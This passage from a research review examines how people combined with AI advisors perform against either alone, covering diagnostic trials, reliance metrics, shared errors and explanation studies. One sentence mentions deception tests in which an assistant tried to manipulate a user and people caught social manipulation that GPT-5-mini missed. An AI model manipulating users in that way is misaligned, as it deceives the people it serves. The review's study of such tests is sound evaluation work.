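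To rule this out, one would need to know how the same person does with and without the AI, but each participant played each product only once. Baek and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound that needs only the scores of two separate groups. Let *a* be the better of a person's score without the model and the model's own score, and *b* the person's score with the model's help. For any score *t*:

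share of people with *b* > *a* ≥ (share with *a* at or below *t*) − (share with *b* at or below *t*)

If 80% of people have an *a* of 0.5 or less, but only 40% have a *b* of 0.5 or less, then at least 40% must have an *a* of 0.5 or less and a *b* above 0.5. The researchers use whichever threshold *t* gives the largest difference. For the three products, they estimate that at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people did better with the model than either baseline.

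These bounds are less secure than they look. With only about 20 people in each group, the largest difference will usually be positive by chance. The model's score is also an average over 100 runs, whereas each person played once. If its recommendations varied as much during the game as they did across those runs, many people who copied them would have beaten its average by luck. The average individual benefit was clearly positive for only one of the three products. The evidence that the group as a whole beat both baselines is much stronger.

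### Doctors using chatbots

Several experiments in medicine have measured how well the model does alone, how well people do without it and how well they do with it. In the best-known early example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked on written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' diagnoses, reasoning and next steps. The doctors with GPT-4 did little or no better than those without it, and far worse than GPT-4 alone.

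Three later trials, with different tasks and scoring, can be set beside it:

| | People without the model | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From Tool to Teammate*, GPT-4 adapted for collaboration | 75% | 90% | 82% and 85% |
| Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, GPT-5 | 37% | 77% | 58% |
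| Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, GPT-4o | 32% | 72% | 78% |

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors could have improved on GPT-4's score by at most 8 points, but those who used the model scored 16 points below it. The realized share was therefore −200% or worse, although this is a rough figure because the scores are medians. One possible reason is that the researchers gave the model the whole case with a carefully refined prompt, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

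Everett and colleagues followed up on this result with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. Doctors using it in two ways scored 85% and 82%, according to figures quoted by Bentegeac and colleagues. The doctors came much closer to the model's score but still did not beat it.

The kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues shows that better prompting alone would not close the gap. Most of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. The 53 who had help from GPT-5 saw suggestions it had already produced, so they did not have to prompt it. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three. When participants were first wrong and GPT-5 was right, they ended up right in 85 of 178 cases, a RAIR of 48%. Only 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The main loss came from rejecting good advice, as in most of the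 imaging data sets with a superior AI.

The rheumatology trial is the exception. Roemer and colleagues gave 34 medical students access to GPT-4o and compared them with 34 who could use only search engines and other conventional sources. The students with GPT-4o got 79 of 102 diagnoses right, while the model's own first suggestion was right 73 times. The students were right 14 of the 29 times the model was wrong, and wrong 8 of the 73 times it was right. The net gain of 6 diagnoses is a realized share of at least 21%, but because the trial used only three different cases, it is weak evidence that students generally beat the model.

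One of those cases shows how a model's wrong suggestion can mislead users. Before using GPT-4o, 74% of the students correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in a 20-year-old woman. The model usually suggested a juvenile form of arthritis instead, and afterwards only 53% were right. Two students asked it about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer. Users can't ask such follow-up questions when an AI only displays a fixed probability.

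Performance on written cases may also be weak evidence of results for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which some clinicians had help from a language model. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had this help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but this could be due to chance. The published summary doesn't include a result for the model working alone, which is needed to tell whether the clinicians captured any available gain.

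### Where conversations lose information

The doctors in these trials received cases that other clinicians had summarized, whereas a member of the public who consults a chatbot has to decide which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each read descriptions of everyday medical situations, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

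The proportion of cases with at least one relevant condition fell at each step:

| | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| By the model, given the full description | 95% |
| By the model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 69% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 35% |

The participants with a chatbot named relevant conditions less often than those without one. The two groups chose the right course of action about equally often (43% overall), while the models alone chose it 56% of the time.

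The fall from 95% to 69% suggests that the models often didn't receive the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with incomplete information. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

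The further fall to under 35% happened after the right condition had come up. The answer wasn't obvious, because the models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

These were 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not show that they do. Bean and colleagues found that exam scores had little relation to how well people did with each model. Tests in which another language model played the patient were also misleading, since these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time.

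The choice of baseline matters here too, because a model given a complete written description has information that a chatbot at home gets only if the user provides it. The gap between 95% and 35% therefore reflects both poor use of advice and the work of gathering the facts.

Conversation also makes reliance harder to measure. RAIR and RSR both require an answer from each person before they see the AI's advice, and neither Bean and colleagues nor Goh and colleagues asked for one. A separate group without the chatbot shows how accurate people are on average, but not which individuals would have been right on their own. In the inventory game, early orders change later decisions, so asking for a first answer and then a revised one would not work for the game as a whole.

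Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's suggestions may change how they answer. In the kidney trial, the group that was about to see GPT-5's suggestions got 25% of its first answers right, compared with 37% for the group that worked without AI. Some participants may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise. If so, the RAIR of 48% includes cases they could have solved without help.

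### What is left for people to add

A better model leaves people fewer errors to correct. When the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, the available gain can't exceed the AI's error rate. On the test of simple facts that Xu and colleagues set aside, GPT-5-mini got 3 of 180 questions wrong, so perfect human corrections could have added less than 2 percentage points.

The errors that remain also tend to be on questions that people find hard. Across the other tests, human majorities were right on 59% of the questions that GPT-5-mini got right, but only 29% of those it got wrong. If a stronger model made half as many errors and people could still correct 29% of them, the available gain would fall from 8.9 points to about 4.5. It would fall further if the stronger model first eliminated the errors that people spot most easily. These are projections, because Xu and colleagues tested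 only one model.

The realized share becomes less informative as the available gain shrinks. In the study by Bean and colleagues, at most 5 points could be gained over the models' own scores in naming medical conditions, and people using the models scored about 60 points lower than the models alone. The realized share is below −1,000%, mostly because the available gain is so small, so the difference in points is more useful.

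The gain may not shrink at the same rate in every task, because a model that is excellent at answering exam questions can still miss things that people notice. In one of the deception tests, where an assistant tried to manipulate a user, people were slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini (83% against 82%) and caught social manipulation that it missed. In the inventory game, people noticed missing deliveries.

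## How much of the shortfall could anyone have avoided?

A low realized share does not have to mean that people used the AI badly, because part of the available gain may be beyond anyone's reach. Imagine a task with two possible answers, an AI that is right 80% of the time, and a person who knows nothing about the subject and guesses. In 100 cases, the typical result is:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
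|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 40 | 10 |
| **Human wrong** | 40 | 10 |

The AI alone gets 80 cases right and the best-of-both ceiling is 90, so the available gain is 10 cases. But in those 10 the person was right only by a lucky guess, and nothing distinguishes them from the 40 cases in which the person guessed wrong and the AI was right. Whether the two agree or disagree, the AI is right four times out of five. The best anyone can do is follow the AI every time, which gets 80 cases right and gives a realized share of zero.

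If the person follows the AI in a random 80% of the disagreements, they are right in 34 of the 50 and in 74 cases overall, a realized share of −60%. The team is 16 cases short of the ceiling, of which 10 were unavoidable and 6 were avoidable.

Anyone who knows which member is better can reach a share of zero by always following that member, so a negative share includes at least some avoidable loss. In the four clinical data sets with negative shares, the clinicians could have done better by always accepting the AI's diagnosis, if they had known it was more accurate than theirs. A share between zero and 100% is harder to judge, because the rest of the gain may not have been obtainable.

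### Luck in real answers

Real people usually know something, but lucky guesses still raise the ceiling. Suppose a person knows the answer in 40 of 100 cases and guesses in the other 60, getting half of those right, for a total of 70. The AI is right in 80% of the cases the person knows and 80% of the cases they guess. The ceiling is then 94, so the available gain is 14 cases more than the AI gets alone. The person's knowledge accounts for 8 of these and lucky guesses for 6.

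If the person can tell when they are guessing, the team can use the person's answers in the 40 cases the person knows and the AI's in the rest, and get 88 right. If the team can see only the two answers, the best rule is again to follow the AI, because it is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. The same answers therefore allow a gain of 8 cases or none, depending on whether the person's confidence is reliable. This may be one reason why the confidence-based rules that Xu and colleagues tested captured so little of the possible gain.

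The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows how much of the available gain can come from luck. On the selected reviews, where people and the AI did little or no better than chance, the available gain was 22 or 23 points. Two people answering by coin toss would have an available gain of 25 points, because each would be right 50% of the time but at least one would be right 75% of the time.

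The correct answer can also depend on luck. Suppose two defendants have identical records, and only one is arrested again. If a judge predicts that both will be arrested again and the AI predicts that neither will, each is right about one defendant, and the ceiling counts both cases as right answers for the team. No rule based on the records could get both right. Similarly, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that perfect accuracy is the wrong standard for AI systems that decline to answer when they are unsure, because even the best possible rule makes errors on ambiguous cases.

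### The optimal combination as a ceiling

The alternative to the best-of-both ceiling is the *optimal combination*, the best decision someone could make from the human's and the AI's information without knowing the correct answer. The *attainable gain* is the accuracy of the optimal combination minus that of the better single member. In the guessing example this is zero, so the share of it that the team captured can't be calculated. In radiology, Agarwal and colleagues estimated an AUC of 0.88 for the optimal combination and 0.85 for the AI, so the attainable gain over the AI alone was small.

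Researchers can find the best-of-both ceiling just by counting, but they have to estimate the optimal combination. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, describes how to do this when the choice is between the human's answer and the AI's. The researcher groups cases that look the same to the decision-maker, meaning they have the same facts, human answer and AI answer. In each group, the optimal choice is to follow the human or the AI, whichever is right more often.

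This works when there are few distinct situations and many cases of each. But if every case is a different text, each group contains one case, and the "optimal" choice is whichever answer turned out to be right. The estimate then equals the best-of-both ceiling, and Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper estimate. For a lower one, they sort similar cases into a limited number of clusters and choose the better team member for each. They check the result on cases they did not use to make the choices, so that lucky choices do not inflate the estimate. The true optimum should lie between the two estimates.

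### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues then split the loss into two parts. They start from an apparent contradiction in earlier research, which arises because people can follow the AI about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. When a team does worse than the AI alone, people seem to have followed the AI too little. But when researchers in several such experiments examined individual decisions, most of the loss seemed to come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following the AI too much.

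Let S be the score of the better single member, O the score of the optimal combination and T the team's score. Let M be the best score possible for someone who adopts the AI's answer in the same fraction of disagreements as the team did, but chooses the best cases in which to do so. Then:

reliance loss = (O − M) ÷ (O − S)

discrimination loss = (M − T) ÷ (O − S)

A team loses part of the attainable gain by switching too often or too rarely, and another part by switching on the wrong cases. The share it obtains is 100% minus these two losses.

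For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 photographs:

| | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 clear photographs | 48 | 12 |
| 40 blurred photographs | 12 | 28 |

Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. The optimal rule, following the AI on clear photographs and the human on blurred ones, gives 76. Someone who switches to the AI's answer on 30 of the clear photographs and 10 of the blurred ones, and can't tell good advice from bad within either type, gets 54 right. If they had made all 40 switches on clear photographs, they would have got 64.

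The reliance loss is therefore 12 out of 16, or 75%, and the discrimination loss is 10 out of 16, or 63%. Together they exceed the attainable gain, so the team's share of it is −38%. Measured against the usual best-of-both ceiling, where the available gain is 40 cases, the team's share is −15%. Even the optimal rule would capture only 40% of that gain. The more realistic ceiling makes positive shares larger and negative shares more negative.

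### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three well-known experiments. For their main results they used the upper estimate, which tends to exaggerate the attainable gain and the discrimination loss, but they reached the same conclusions with the lower one.

In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone beat the teams in almost every condition. Even the optimal combination was only slightly better than the AI, so the experiment could not have shown much complementarity however well people combined their judgments with the AI's.

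Lai and Tan had also found that people did better when they knew the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of the words behind its verdict. Guo and colleagues found similar reliance losses in the two conditions, but a smaller discrimination loss when the accuracy was stated. They conclude that knowing the accuracy helped people recognize when the AI was better, which is surprising because the stated accuracy was the same for every review.

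A simpler possibility is that a lower discrimination loss only means people followed the AI more. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements and the person is right in the other 10. Under the upper estimate, the optimal rule gets all 100 right. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 80 disagreements chosen at random gets 74 right on average, when 90 was possible with that many switches. Someone who always switches gets 90, the only score possible with 100 switches. Both have a reliance loss of 10 cases, but the first has a discrimination loss of 16 and the second has none, although neither can tell good advice from bad.

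The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used four-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the teams did better than either alone, with or without explanations. The reanalysis shows that the teams obtained only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was optimal, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

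In the third, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own before seeing it. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

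The framework covers only choices between two given answers, so it doesn't apply to someone who settles on a price between their own estimate and the AI's. It also can't show whether people chose the wrong cases because they misjudged the AI or because they misjudged themselves.

### Information that people leave unused

In later work, Guo and colleagues asked what information people fail to use. They reason that any information a person uses must affect their decisions. If a cue could still improve on the best prediction that anyone could make from those decisions, the person has left some of its value unused:

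unused value = best score from decisions and cue − best score from decisions alone

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) applied this to an experiment on deepfakes, videos manipulated with AI. Participants estimated the probability that a video was fake, saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 65% of the time, and could then revise their estimate. Seven visible features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face, served as cues. A flickering face was the cue with the most unused value for people and the least for the AI. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced this unused value, but most of it remained.

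Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, put all the decisions in this experiment on one scale. Zero is the best score possible without any information, and 100% is the best score possible with all the cues and decisions together. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total, people's first answers about 15%, and their answers after seeing the AI about 30%. If we treat these figures like accuracies, the team did 35 points worse than the AI when it could have done 35 points better, so it captured −100% of the possible gain. Much of this loss was avoidable, since participants could have copied the AI's number.

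The same paper includes data on four yes-or-no tasks, in which 1,088 participants gave their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. The second column below shows how much the AI's information could have reduced average squared error beyond the best use of people's own answers. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Possible reduction | Actual reduction | Actual ÷ possible |
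|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

The percentages slightly overstate how much of the possible improvement people achieved. Correcting the biases in people's own answers would have reduced the error further, so the full possible reduction is larger than the table shows. The percentages also measure improvement over the unaided human, not over whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Even so, people achieved at most about a third of the possible improvement. Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI's unused information predicts how much people improve, but the relationship is loose. People improved more than twice as much in the cities task as in the census task, although less improvement was possible in the cities task.

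An experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices also suggests that useful information does not automatically lead to better decisions. Participants worked with one of two AIs that were about equally accurate. One used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, so it could add more to people's own estimates (an improvement of 4.6 percentage points in average error, compared with 2.0 for the other). Yet people's errors fell by similar amounts, 6.2 and 6.0 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI that used those features had a clear advantage only when the display highlighted where its information added to what people already knew.

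People can also add information that an AI lacks. Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on a set of chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the correct answer rather than other radiologists' opinions. Each model added information missing from the reports, amounting to at least 20% of the total available, and the reports also added information to every model. The 20% figure is probably too high, because the researchers reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", discarding everything else the radiologist had written.

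### How shared errors shrink the gain

Combining a human and an AI gains less when both rely on the same evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe the result of AI assistance as the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for using it badly, and they prove that this holds exactly for squared error and several other measures. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would incur no penalty, so they could never do worse with the AI than without it.

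They then work out what happens to a person with *correlation neglect*, which this report calls signal dependence neglect. This person knows exactly how reliable their own estimate and the AI's are but treats the two as independent. In the model, the human and the AI each average a selection of equally informative clues with normally distributed errors. The *overlap* is the fraction of the AI's clues that the human already has.

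Suppose someone with no clues would have an average squared error of 1, and the person and the AI would each have an error of 0.5 alone. The formulas of Amin and colleagues then give these results:

| Overlap | Lowest possible error | Attainable gain | Error of a person who ignores overlap | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 78% |
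| 80% | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.51 | −42% |

As overlap rises from zero to 80%, the attainable gain falls by more than four fifths, and nobody could prevent this. The person's mistake of counting evidence twice also does more harm, until they would do better without the AI. When overlap is below 50%, the AI always helps a person who makes this mistake. Above 50%, it helps only if it is accurate enough, and above 75% in this example, the team can never do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the AI improves and the person does not, the AI alone eventually does best at any overlap above zero. These thresholds would differ for people who also underweight the AI, as the radiologists may have done, because that would limit the harm from counting evidence twice.

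Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that no rule for combining two answers using each member's confidence can beat the better member once the correlation between the members' errors passes a certain limit. They assume normally distributed evidence of equal variability. The limit is about 0.5 for two equally accurate members who do little better than chance on a two-choice task, and lower when there are more options. In data on 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, pairings below the limit gained 4.2 points on average, and those above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance.

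The data fit the general idea, but the claim of impossibility is too strong. If two equally good members have normally distributed errors, averaging their evidence cancels some of the noise unless the errors are identical. In the paper's example, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Under these assumptions, averaging would still raise their accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. The paper also illustrates its limit with members who are 80% accurate, although its simple formula holds only near 50%. It is safer to conclude that strongly shared errors leave very little to gain.

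People may also be unable to obtain a gain safely because they don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a perfectly rational person who knows how the AI's predictions relate to their own but not how closely they track the truth. The person wants a rule that is certain not to do worse than ignoring the AI, whatever its quality turns out to be, and that does better in at least some circumstances. For predictions with normally distributed errors, scored by squared error, such a rule exists only if:

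largest possible shared error < smallest possible link between AI and truth × fraction of the human's variation that is error

Here "shared error" and "link" are covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any reliable positive link between the AI and the truth is enough. If they tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be better or the person worse. Byun and Wilder show that similar conclusions hold for some yes-or-no decisions and some errors that are not normally distributed.

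This standard is demanding, since many people would accept a rule that is likely to help but not guaranteed to. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found that the two sets of errors were positively correlated in both data sets. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions of 43 social science experiments, where the cautious rule reduced the error by about 3% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, where the rule brought no improvement.

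The second figure warrants caution because the questions or the scoring may have been unusual. The average squared error was 0.51 for the people and 0.45 for the model, whereas answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Forecasters rarely do so much worse than that.

### Choices in measurement that move the share

Researchers can also change the realized share without any change in the teams' behaviour, for example by choosing whether to identify the better member for each pair or for the whole group. Suppose the AI scores 70%, half of the participants score 60% alone and the other half score 80%. The participants average 70%, the same as the AI, so the group baseline is 70%. Within pairs, the better member is the AI at 70% in half of the cases and the person at 80% in the other half, so the pair baseline averages 75%. If the teams average 74% and the ceiling is 85%, the realized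 share is 27% with the group baseline and −10% with the pair baseline.

The individual standard comes closer to testing whether each team beats its better member, but it is sensitive to chance when each person judges few cases. If a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time in the long run, and their errors are independent, the higher of their two scores on 16 cases will average about 76%. A team that is also right 70% of the time would then appear to lose about 6 points.

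The choice of test cases can matter even more. For the group that saw explanations, reweighting the selected hotel reviews to match the AI's normal accuracy lowered the share of the possible gain captured from about 11% to around −250%.

Errors in the reference answers can make a team's share of the possible gain look smaller than it is. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-choice cases, with the AI right on 60 and the person on 40. If the reference answer is wrong in a fifth of each group, the AI appears to be right on 56 and the person on 44. A team that decided all 100 correctly would get credit for only 80. That is 24 more than the AI alone, out of a possible 44, so the team would appear to capture 55% of the gain instead of 100%. Such errors are most likely where experts disagree, and those may also be the cases on which the person and the AI differ.

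Finally, the share is often calculated from few cases. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, only disagreements can show whether someone relied on the AI, and these become rare as both members improve. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 90%, with independent errors, 40 cases will contain about six disagreements, and the person will be right in only about two of them. Experiments therefore need more cases when the AI is more accurate.

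### Why keep the best-of-both ceiling?

Despite its flaws, the best-of-both ceiling is easy to calculate from four counts, and two researchers with the same data will get the same number. But an estimate of the optimal combination's performance depends on which cues the researcher includes, how they group the cases and how much data they have. If the data lack an important cue, the estimate will be too low, and an avoidable loss will look unavoidable.

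The optimal combination also depends on how well first answers represent what people know. In the kidney trial, some participants may have put less effort into their first answers because they were about to see GPT-5's suggestions. An estimate based on such answers would understate what the doctors could contribute. A conversation might also bring out facts that a first answer omits, such as a symptom the doctor noticed but did not think important. Guo, Wu and Yiu explicitly exclude from their limit any discussion that produces new answers.

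The best-of-both ceiling is also not always the higher of the two. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. The chance of disease is only 6.5% after one alarm but 83% after both. If the treatment is risky enough to be justified only above 50%, neither the doctor nor the AI would treat any sick patients when acting alone, so the best-of-both ceiling would be zero sick patients treated. By combining the two alarms, the team could correctly treat about half of the sick patients.

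## What raises the share of the gain that is captured?

Remedies for the avoidable part of the shortfall can change the information people see with the AI's advice, how people compare themselves with the AI, which cases they decide, or who combines the two judgments. Developers can also change the AI itself. Hemmer and colleagues did this with their complementary image classifier, though most of the improvement came from a larger available gain.

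### Do explanations help?

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone still did better than the people it was helping in all the recent studies they tabulated. In such a study, an explanation can look useful just because it leads people to follow an AI that is better than they are.

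Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered the LSAT questions from the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Every assisted participant saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlights on informative words in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI, because it was only 84% accurate.

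All the teams achieved complementarity, but adding explanations to the confidence display did not detectably improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, a realized share of at least 31%. Those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

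Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, which helps only if they can find a better answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

Later work mostly agrees. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but showing explanations with the AI's predictions helped no more than showing the predictions alone. Schemmer and colleagues found a partial exception, a nine-point rise in RAIR with highlighted words.

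A larger exception involves explanations written by a language model. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from GPT-5 that were right 60% of the time:

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
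| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who saw GPT-5's own explanation beat the AI. They followed the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. Explanations had rarely achieved both before. Each group had only 20 people, but differences this large are unlikely to arise by chance. Nobody answered the questions without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether this group also beat unaided people.

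The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles in which people work out a missing panel. People alone scored 25%, the AI 60%, and people with various kinds of help between 53.5% and 60.5%. Explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model, made no detectable difference. In a separate experiment with 27 people, accuracy on such puzzles rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation as well raised their confidence but left their accuracy at 50%.

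The results may differ because readers can check an argument about an LSAT question line by line against the text, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. The two tasks also used different models, which could explain some of the difference.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

A confidence score can help people choose when to follow an AI only if the AI's correct answers tend to get higher scores than its wrong ones. Calibration is a separate property, because developers can rescale the scores to match the AI's accuracy without changing which answers score higher.

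Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much the separation in confidence between right and wrong answers matters. They measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

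In the experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and named the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and finally learned the correct answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs. The shares in the last column are this report's own calculations, which assume that people and AI made independent errors.

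| AI's accuracy | Separation | People before advice | People after advice | Realized share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 5% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 16% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 39% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 67% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 89% |

Four of the AIs were equally accurate, yet the share of the possible gain that people captured ranged from almost nothing to two thirds. The fifth AI was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, but they did better with it than others did with an AI that was 66% accurate and whose confidence was less informative. The most accurate model may therefore not be the best partner. If the people were guessing, however, they should follow the AI every time, and only its accuracy would matter.

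However, a separation of 0.99 means that the AI's confidence almost perfectly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, and Li and Steyvers found that this separation varies widely among real language models. On the deception tests that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini's confidence barely distinguished the two. People in the dot experiment also saw the correct answer each time, so they could learn how much to rely on the AI's confidence.

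### Helping people judge themselves

People also need to know how likely they themselves are to be right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. Statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time, and those they called certainly true were false 16% of the time.

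The researchers estimated that these participants would gain 2.2 percentage points of accuracy if they used the evidence perfectly. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own evidence would add 1.7 points, and correcting only the weight they gave the AI would add 0.1. The radiologists who read chest X-rays seemed to give the AI too little weight but not to overrate their own evidence. This may be because professionals know their own abilities better than laypeople do, but the two estimates also come from different methods.

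Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to correct people's sense of how likely they were to be right on each case. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first judged some practice cases, and a program worked out the rules they seemed to be using, such as predicting a high income for married people with degrees. Participants could edit these rules. The program then applied the rules to past cases similar to the new one, and used the share the rules got right as an estimate of how likely the person was to be right, to compare with the AI's confidence.

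The researchers tested three ways of using the comparison, with 56 to 59 people in each group:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% |
| People alone | 72.1% |
| People shown the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| People shown both estimates | 75.8% |
| People answer first if they are the likelier to be right, and otherwise see the AI's answer at once | 76.7% |
| People don't see the AI's answer if they are the likelier to be right | 75.4% |

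The groups using the three methods scored 3 to 5 points higher than either people or the AI alone. People alone were right in about 80% of the cases the AI got right, so only the AI was right in about 14% of all cases. The groups therefore captured roughly 24% to 33% of the available gain. Only the group that sometimes answered first was clearly better than people who saw the AI's confidence. The differences for the other two groups could be due to chance.

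The improvement over the confidence display came mainly from people rejecting wrong advice more often, while they accepted right advice about as often as before. Hiding the AI's answer protected people best from its errors but also kept correct answers from them. Of the people shown both estimates, a quarter said they ignored the numbers, and almost as many doubted that a program could estimate their abilities.

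The method also takes a lot of work, because every user has to judge practice cases and check a list of rules before it can help. It suits tasks with a few clear facts per case better than tasks that involve X-rays or conversations.

### Thinking first, training and feedback

A simpler remedy is to make everyone think before they see the AI's answer. Ma and colleagues note that this approach, known as *cognitive forcing*, makes people rely on AI less. That helps if they were relying on it too much, but it can do harm if the AI is better and people already reject most of its useful corrections, as they did in four of the seven clinical data sets. In the heart-trace study, readers who gave their own diagnosis first ended up far less accurate than those who saw the AI's from the start. The version Ma and colleagues tested avoids part of this problem because it asks people to answer first only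 when they are likely to be the better judge.

Training and feedback have produced modest results so far. Participants in the Wikipedia experiment saw the right answer after every statement, and over 30 or 40 statements they became faster but hardly more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and it misled them on 1.7%, and their reliance became better calibrated. Feedback may take more than one session to work, or may have to show people their own pattern of errors as well as the answer to each case.

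Results in the wider literature are mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers on appropriate reliance and counted seven interventions with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect.

### Sending each case to one decision-maker

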